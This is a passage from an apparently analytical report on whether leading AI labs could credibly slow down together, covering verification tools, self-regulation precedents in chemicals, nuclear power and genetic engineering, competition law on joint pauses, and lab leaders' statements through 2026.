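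The reasons for the final release show how much one lab's restraint depends on other labs. OpenAI reported little misuse and said that readers in a survey by its partners at Cornell University rated the largest version only slightly more credible than the one before, at 6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10. Solaiman and colleagues also argued that withholding the model no longer offered much protection because determined people could replicate it, much as a hunter in a stag hunt has little reason to stay at his post if he expects the others to leave theirs.

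A developer can also fail at restraint by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the model itself later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, records that the model leaked 12 days later. A rival would struggle to tell a leak like this from a broken promise.

In June 2022 three competitors went further and agreed on a text. *Best practices for deploying language models* (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, 2022) advised companies to publish and enforce rules for the use of their models, to reduce and document harmful behaviour, and to share what they learned about safety and misuse. Anthropic and Google Cloud publicly welcomed the recommendations. Companies selling access to language models already had commercial reasons to keep spam and abuse off their services, and much of the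 advice therefore fits a harmony game. Outsiders could read a company's rules but not see how strictly it enforced them. Nothing in the text limited how large a model a company could train, or how soon, so a lab that meant to race could have signed it without changing its plans.

NDTV reports that Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first with a popular product, which a lab bent on winning would have found hard to do. This may have been the largest sacrifice a lab has made for restraint, but few people saw it, and rivals that knew about the model could have put the delay down to technical faults or a shortage of computing power. No one reciprocated, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

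### Ten ways to make a claim checkable

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to replace such guesswork with evidence. They wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be wrong and that others can check against evidence. In one of their examples, a developer wants to check whether its competitors will follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technical standards and institutions rather than an aircraft manufacturer's safety publicity.

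They made ten recommendations, four about institutions, three about software and three about hardware. The table shows what a rival lab could learn from each mechanism and how far the mechanism had developed by the end of 2022.

| Mechanism | What a rival could learn | State at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Whether the lab is doing what it promised | A few outside tests of unreleased models, but no regular audits |
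| Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults | That the lab looks for faults | In use at several labs |
| Bounties for finding bias or safety faults | Which faults the lab missed | A few trials |
| Sharing of incidents | Past failures, if the lab reports them | A public database |
| Audit trails | When the lab trained and tested a system, if the log is complete | Internal logs, but no common standard |
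| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | Whether a model works as the lab claims | Early research |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Facts about a model or its data, without a copy of either | Open-source tools |
| Secure hardware | Which program ran on a chip | Common on ordinary processors, new on AI chips |
| Precise measurement of computing | How much a project used | Voluntary figures, but no common standard |
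| Computing power for academics | Whether outsiders can reproduce the lab's results | Grants, far below the labs' own resources |

Most of these would help a lab show that it tests its systems. Showing that it has slowed down is harder, because the lab has to convince others that it isn't secretly running a large training project. Even a perfect test of a finished model can't establish that. Only audits, audit trails, secure hardware and measuring computing use address this directly, and they work best together.

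Brundage and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who knows how much computing power a lab has and compares it with the amount the lab reports using. If a lab's chips can do 100 units of work in a month and its declared projects account for 70, the auditor can ask about the other 30. Chips suit this kind of accounting because inspectors can count them, whereas people can copy data, code and models with almost no effort.

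Secure hardware could make the lab's answer more believable. In remote attestation, a computer uses a stored secret key to sign a record of the software it is running, which someone elsewhere can then check. Protecting the computation may slow it down a little. In one test on an ordinary processor, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes with protection and 12.3 without. The larger obstacle was that designers might have to redevelop the protection for each new AI chip.

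Cloud companies could also have served as witnesses, since a few of them supplied much of the computing that labs used. But they weren't neutral, because Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI's success and Google had one in DeepMind's.

Auditors who rely on the lab for access have a similar problem, because they may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who tests a model before its general release. By the end of 2022, no such board governed access to the leading labs' models.

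Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran a named test, but can hardly confirm that the lab is "safe". They also warned that checkable claims may go unchecked. Writing the checks into the terms of a pact between labs would address both problems. Their appendix on arms control says states are more likely to keep an agreement if it clearly defines what is permitted and forbidden, if they can verify compliance, and if it needs few parties. This suggests that a pact between labs would need the same features. In 2022 the number of leading labs was small enough, but they had not agreed on what to permit and forbid, and had no means of verifying compliance.

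### Evaluators and a delay in 2026

Labs still announce models they don't release. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only selected partners access to the model, which was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a *Time* article on how common such restrictions have become. These restrictions may well protect the public, but they have the same weakness as the GPT-2 release as signals to rivals, because a lab can withhold a model and still use it to build the next one.

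Giving outside evaluators access addresses verification more directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

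This access is an instalment cost, which a lab bears for as long as the evaluators stay. Their presence would hurt a lab with a secret project much more than an honest lab, so the access meets Kydd's test better than the GPT-2 release or the 2022 recommendations. It could also expose hidden capabilities, which make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, which resembles the turn-taking that Askell and colleagues recommended, although OpenAI may have had other reasons.

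The evaluators have much of what an auditor needs under the 2020 proposals, namely access to private information and the right to publish. They are less independent than Brundage and colleagues wanted, because the labs set the terms of access and no outside body can require labs to grant it. Evaluators inside a company might notice an undeclared training run, but they would need a full account of the company's computing use to certify that there is none.

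Anthropic has also made a claim that such an account could test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The decision went slightly beyond the company's position in June. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic indicated then that it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could catch up.

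Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026). A delay that does little for safety can still be a good signal if the lab gives up a lot by making it. But if this delay sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, a lab that meant to race could accept it too. Any sales Anthropic loses by launching its next model weeks late would be stronger evidence of its intent.

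The announcement meets one of the 2020 demands, since "no pretraining before January" is precise enough to be true or false, but no outside party has verified it. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could confirm to OpenAI that the run hadn't started if Anthropic gave it the necessary records and let it report on them. A joint slowdown would need the same check at every leading lab for as long as the slowdown lasted.

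## Precedents in chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Advocates of cooperation between AI labs cited three cases in which competitors had tried to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues cited Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants. Grace cited the biologists who paused some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974. Studies of Responsible Care found no sign that joining it reduced pollution. The other two efforts worked better, but under conditions that AI labs mostly lacked before 2023.

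### Chemical companies that joined without complying

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. They also found that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company couldn't repair the damage alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

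Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

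King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than similar firms. These heavier polluters may have had the most to learn from other members, and they also had the most to gain from a membership that made them look like everyone else.

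After 1990, the yearly fall in toxic emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme, but by less than two points among members. King and Lenox also found that members improved more slowly than non-members when each firm was measured against similar facilities. This second difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that membership worsened firms' performance is therefore weak, and no test showed that membership improved it.

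Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways the data don't capture. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. That increase is equal to nearly four years of the average decline across the sample, which was about 4% a year.

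The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average change in pollution per employee, except in some versions of the analysis, where toxic air pollution increased by 7% to 9%. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants.

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a figure of 0.66 accidents. The contrast with pollution may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from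 routine emissions. Members may have followed the codes where doing so was in their own interest anyway, as players do in a harmony game.

Joining a programme like this can be a reason for rivals to trust a firm less. Suppose that half of all firms are careful, and that 40% of the careful firms join but 60% of the careless ones do. Then only 40% of members are careful, compared with 50% of all firms. Outside checks make it harder to join just for show. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

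### Nuclear utilities that inspect one another

The nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident happened at one company's plant, but it kept the whole American industry from expanding for more than three decades, so every utility had an interest in the safety of the country's worst-run plant.

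The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when considering whether oil companies should set up a similar body. At the time, 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

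Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurance company also saw the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none ever left.

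The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has legal authority over INPO's members, which INPO itself lacks, and conducts its own inspections. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, describes how the two worked together. The NRC's inspectors could read INPO's reports but had to keep them confidential, since INPO believed that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them. About a dozen times in two years, the NRC held back a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry, but not the public.

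INPO sometimes got results without the regulator. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It had less success with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president set out the history in a letter to the company's directors, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC for the company. Inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant the lowest grade a year later. INPO repeatedly warned the chief executive, but management was defensive. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

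The commission treated Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power, because INPO's later criticism contributed to several executives losing their jobs. But 27 months had passed since INPO's first warning, and the plant ran until the NRC stopped it. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The company's peers could see exactly what was wrong and stood to suffer from an accident, but they couldn't make it change in time.

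American nuclear plants became safer after 1979, with fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation exposure. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was also regulating the plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

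### The pause on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

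In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments were among the first to give them up. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next.

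About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. They agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. The pause had lasted seven months, and researchers appear to have kept to it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. Compliance was voluntary for private companies.

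The biologists had no inspectors during the pause, but the need to publish partly took their place. Academics gain from an experiment by publishing it, and publication would have revealed a breach. This check was imperfect. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the breach became public only months later.

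### How AI labs compared

The last column of the table describes the leading AI labs as they were at the end of 2022.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 130 firms in 1990, 160 by 1996 | 26 utilities | Any laboratory with the technique, though few led the field | A handful of leading labs |
| Could the others see a breach? | Partly, from public emissions reports | Yes, at inspections | Usually, once the work appeared in print | Rarely |
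| Shared loss | The industry's reputation | Public consent to nuclear power | An outbreak, or restrictions on research | A catastrophe, though labs disagreed about how likely it was |
| Outside enforcement of the promise | None before certification | The NRC and the insurer | None during the pause, then the NIH | None |

AI labs had the advantage of being few in number, but their joint promises otherwise most resembled Responsible Care. The recommendations that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published in 2022 also left each company to judge its own compliance and set no penalty for failing. AI labs were even harder to check than chemical firms, because no public register recorded what they trained or how they tested it. King and Lenox thought that a study like theirs of Responsible Care would be almost impossible in many other industries.

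King and Lenox noted that overfishing hurts the fishermen who do it, whereas pollution hurt chemical firms mainly through their reputation, which a trade association can also protect with publicity. Several AI lab leaders said they feared the catastrophe itself. If they meant it, they had a stronger reason to comply than the chemical companies did. However, signing a shared code doesn't show that a lab has that fear, and a lab without it has the same reason to sign as a dirty chemical company. The accident figures also suggest that labs might keep the precautions that spare them an embarrassing failure and neglect the ones that mostly protect other people.

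INPO is the most encouraging precedent for inspection, but regulation limited competition between its member utilities, so a careful one had little reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. This gave them low exposure, one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues listed. Their plants also used a few well-known designs, whereas AI labs guard their methods. The commission raised similar doubts about copying INPO in the oil industry, where companies compete with technology they want to keep secret.

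Two facts in the commission's report weaken this objection. Airlines compete for customers, yet their major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The nuclear utilities were not close-knit before Three Mile Island either, and officials remembered each one behaving like an "independent barony". But the airlines had a federal regulator, and the utilities came together only after an accident that frightened them all, whereas AI labs in 2022 had neither a regulator of that kind nor such an accident. Askell and colleagues had themselves suggested that INPO did better than Responsible Care because the NRC could impose real penalties. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that effective programmes use pressure from government or outside groups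 to discipline their members.

INPO would also be an incomplete model for a slowdown, because its inspectors evaluate known reactors and don't have to search for hidden ones.

The recombinant DNA pause is the closest of the three to a restraint agreement, because scientists put off experiments that they were able to do and wanted to do. But they gave up much less than an AI lab would in a pause. They deferred two kinds of experiment for seven months and carried on with the rest of their work, and few of them had investors or products. A lab that stopped training larger models would give up the main source of its future revenue.

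Still, biologists compete for credit and prizes, and the scientists who signed the 1974 letter risked being overtaken by someone else. They made the risk tolerable by naming the experiments, keeping the list short and arranging a meeting at which the pause could end. AI labs could do the same. Grace proposed that they agree in advance on precautions for specific future situations, as the biologists had done at Asilomar, including when to stop a line of research. The San Francisco group's breach suggests that such an agreement becomes harder to keep as the prize gets closer, even for scientists who depend on the funder that wrote the rules.

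## Whether competition law stood in the way

AI labs sell competing products, unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974. Competitors who agree to hold products back may be breaking competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, even if their motive is safety. The law may partly explain why labs signed no restraint agreement before 2023, but there is little evidence that it deterred them.

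### The American rule and the engineers' defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab doesn't violate it by delaying a model on its own, even if the lab hopes that rivals will follow. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, or *per se*, without considering the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes output restrictions as limits on the production, development or availability of products, and a joint pause fits that description.

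The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid low and then do inferior work, endangering the public. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and the Court thought that an exception for potentially dangerous goods would amount to repealing it. The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for agreements not to race, as O'Keefe (2021) pointed out in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, so a lab could lose even if it convinced a court that competition was making AI dangerous.

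Later cases left some room for safety rules. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Court acknowledged that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. But it said safety standards could help competition if they were based on expert judgement and set through a process that kept firms from using them to stifle rivals. In *California Dental* (1999), it required a fuller analysis of how a dental association's limits on advertising affected competition, partly because patients find it hard to judge what dentists offer.

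O'Keefe, who first posted his analysis in July 2020, used these cases to look for a lawful way to agree not to build unsafe AI. He suggested a code of ethics for AI engineers. He argued that courts might weigh the code's effects, rather than condemn it outright, only if a professional body issued it, it didn't directly set prices or output, and it corrected a market failure, such as customers knowing less than engineers about whether a system is safe. He didn't claim that the code would survive this weighing. He compared the code to medical codes that forbid unscientific treatments. In 1983, a federal appeals court declined to condemn one of these outright, although chiropractors accused the American Medical Association of using it to drive them out of business.

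The code would also have to benefit the people who buy AI. O'Keefe thought that only one of the market failures Askell and colleagues described would help in court, namely that customers can't assess safety. Reducing the danger to the public, which is the main reason for wanting the code, would not count as a benefit to competition. O'Keefe also argued that a ban on a defective product doesn't set the level of output. That defence would be harder to make for a general limit on speed, which would delay safe systems along with unsafe ones.

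### Article 101 and its exemption

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which applies to any company whose agreements affect trade within the EU, wherever the company is based. A company that breaches it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and sued for damages. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined how Article 101 would apply to fourteen proposed kinds of cooperation between AI companies.

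An "agreement" under Article 101 can be very informal. EU authorities have applied the word to gentlemen's agreements and to conditional deals reached during negotiations, and companies can break the law by making an agreement they never carry out. If an agreement restricts competition "by object", meaning by its nature, nobody has to prove that it did harm. Hua and Belfield's examples include limiting output, paying a competitor to delay a product, and exchanging information that reduces uncertainty about what a competitor will do. In a stag hunt, reducing that uncertainty is the purpose of talking. Labs would therefore have to be careful about what they told one another, since a release date reveals more about a lab's commercial plans than the results of a safety test do.

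Companies can still rely on an exemption in Article 101(3) if they prove four things:

1. the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
3. the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it;
4. the agreement doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

For the third condition, companies have to explain why they couldn't have achieved the same result alone. Labs in a stag hunt would have a good answer, since none of them would dare to slow down without the others. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because a pause works best if every leading lab joins, and each lab that joins reduces the competition that is left. The labs might reply that they would still compete on price and with their existing models.

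Labs would have to assess for themselves whether an agreement complied with EU competition law. The EU stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004, and as of 12 September 2026 its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covered sustainability standards (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Hua and Belfield concluded that companies could cooperate without serious legal trouble if they structured their agreements carefully. Under their tests, agreements are safest when partners combine different skills, such as different research abilities, to produce something neither could produce alone, and riskiest when direct competitors limit what they make or when they launch it. The clause in OpenAI's Charter belongs near the risky end, because a company that stops competing to help a rival effectively shuts down part of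 its business. They also considered whether making such a promise and carrying it out years later could count as a single continuing breach.

American law raises a similar problem. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help, and once the two settled the terms, they might have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

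### Four agreements compared

The table applies these rules to four agreements that labs might make. The entries are estimates because the outcome would depend on the exact terms.

| Agreement | Sherman Act | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Courts would probably weigh its effects | Good prospects if the partners have different skills |
| A common testing standard | Courts would probably weigh its effects if experts set it on the merits | Depends on whether consumers benefit and whether a milder rule would do |
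| A joint delay of releases | Serious risk that courts condemn it outright | Probably a restriction by object |
| A joint cap on training | Serious risk that courts condemn it outright | Probably a restriction by object, since the article lists limits on "technical development" |

Joint research has the most protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and the partners can limit damages to actual losses. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect labs that also agreed to stop training until the research was finished.

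A testing standard can turn into a joint delay if labs also agree to withhold any model that fails. If they agree only on how to test, each can still release whatever it likes. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that goes further. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead ranks three versions of the scheme by legal risk. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk because there is no agreement. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failure still holds back another lab's product. A formal agreement among the labs is the most likely to be illegal.

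A cap on training would restrict products that don't exist yet, so the affected market is hard to define. But Hua and Belfield note that proving a breach of Article 101 doesn't always require defining the market.

Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the labs had an agreement. Each lab may legally hold back alone, which is the risky choice in a stag hunt, but the law restricts the contracts that would make holding back less risky.

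The expected cost of a lawsuit could outweigh the benefit of an agreement. In the running example, an agreement that both labs keep raises each lab's payoff from 5 to 10. Suppose signing it gives a lab a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit to a plaintiff whose loss was 6. Private plaintiffs who win under the Sherman Act receive three times their loss, so the expected cost is 5.4, which exceeds the gain of 5, and the lab does better not to sign. If damages were limited to the actual loss, the expected cost would be 1.8 and signing would be worthwhile.

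### Evidence of deterrence before 2023

Askell and colleagues mentioned the problem of competition law in 2019. O'Keefe analysed it in detail, as did Hua and Belfield, who warned that legal uncertainty could discourage companies even if no authority ever investigated them. But these were predictions about what might deter labs, and Hua and Belfield expressly did not address how likely companies were to cooperate. No lab is known to have abandoned a joint slowdown before 2023 because its lawyers advised against it.

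No lab is known to have asked for clearance in that period either. Under the US Department of Justice's "business review" procedure, companies can describe a plan and the department explains how it would apply antitrust law to it. A lab that seriously wanted an agreement and feared only the law could have used this procedure. Labs also had more official guidance then than they did later. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, had published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024.

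Another possible explanation for this silence is that companies' lawyers stopped the idea long before anyone drafted a request, which outsiders might not learn because legal advice is usually confidential. The withdrawn guidelines acknowledged that companies might avoid useful collaborations if they thought officials were hostile to them. But the law treats a common testing standard much more leniently than a joint delay, and the leading labs had not agreed on a standard by the end of 2022 either. Three companies did publish joint recommendations on language models that year, so the law didn't prevent all cooperation between rivals.

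A later case is just as hard to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only models already public. Felstead suggests that the labs may have avoided unreleased models because they feared competition authorities. They might equally have wanted to protect trade secrets.

Competition law therefore does not explain much about why labs did so little of the safer kinds of cooperation. It could well have stopped a joint slowdown if labs had been ready to agree on one, but the other explanations for the lack of an agreement suggest that they were not.

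### Requests for a waiver in 2026

The legal risk became much more concrete in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

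Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, publicly requesting a waiver will itself carry a legal risk.

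The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their case depends on showing that the companies made an agreement, and several executives publicly supporting the same idea may not be enough. But the lawsuit shows that the fear of being sued was reasonable, at least by 2026.

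Officials were unsympathetic to the companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had voted in 2024 against withdrawing the guidelines. But in September 2026 he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By early October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration described the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The accord that the White House arranged at the end of September does not replace an exemption. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so its signatories could not tell a court that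 the law had required them to cooperate.

Lawyers and commentators disagreed about whether labs needed an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed an exemption, but many of them wanted official guidance or a business review letter. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another thought that the 1978 engineers' case might prevent the authorities from weighing safety against competition.

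In March 2026 Felstead had proposed several narrower changes. Congress could extend the research act to output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as they were temporary and open to review. It could also pass a law similar to the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Alternatively, the authorities could reissue their guidelines with a section on AI safety. By late June, the Department of Justice and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating what guidance the authorities should give.

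Felstead points out that a law requiring every lab to stop at specified levels of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Under a law like the one Amodei outlined in November 2026, labs would no longer need the agreement that Section 1 might forbid.

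## What lab leaders said about slowing down together

Legal permission for a joint slowdown would have mattered only if lab leaders wanted one. Several of them talked about restraint before 2023, but hardly any said they would hold back if their rivals did, as a willing player in a stag hunt would. Demis Hassabis came closest, at a conference in 2017. Most other early statements expressed alarm or called for government regulation. The clearest statements of this conditional willingness date from 2026.

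Four questions help separate a conditional offer to hold back from a general worry. Would the speaker's lab hold back alone or with others? What event would lead it to do so? Would its decision depend on what rivals do? Could anyone tell if the lab broke its word?

### Alarm and regulation, 2014 and 2015

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). He wanted people to be very careful with AI but did not suggest that any developer hold back.

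Sam Altman expressed the same alarm at greater length. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He proposed remedies in a second post, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March 2015. He was not yet in a position to slow anything down, because he was then president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and OpenAI did not exist until that December.

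In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked every government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how they worked. Past "a certain checkpoint", which he didn't define, the rules might require computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement, and outside review of parts of the code. Governments would also fund groups that complied. Altman expected most large companies and investors to obey because they don't want to break major laws, and he doubted that a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

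These posts contain both a trigger and a means of checking, which most of the later statements don't. But Altman was calling for regulation, not making an offer to rivals. A law would bind every developer, so none would have to trust the others to be cautious. He also didn't want everyone to slow down equally. He hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", though every lab would probably count itself among the good guys.

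Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who had joined the field the year before. So the future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to restrain AI developers before either ran a lab, although Amodei may not have agreed with the proposals.

### Hassabis at Asilomar

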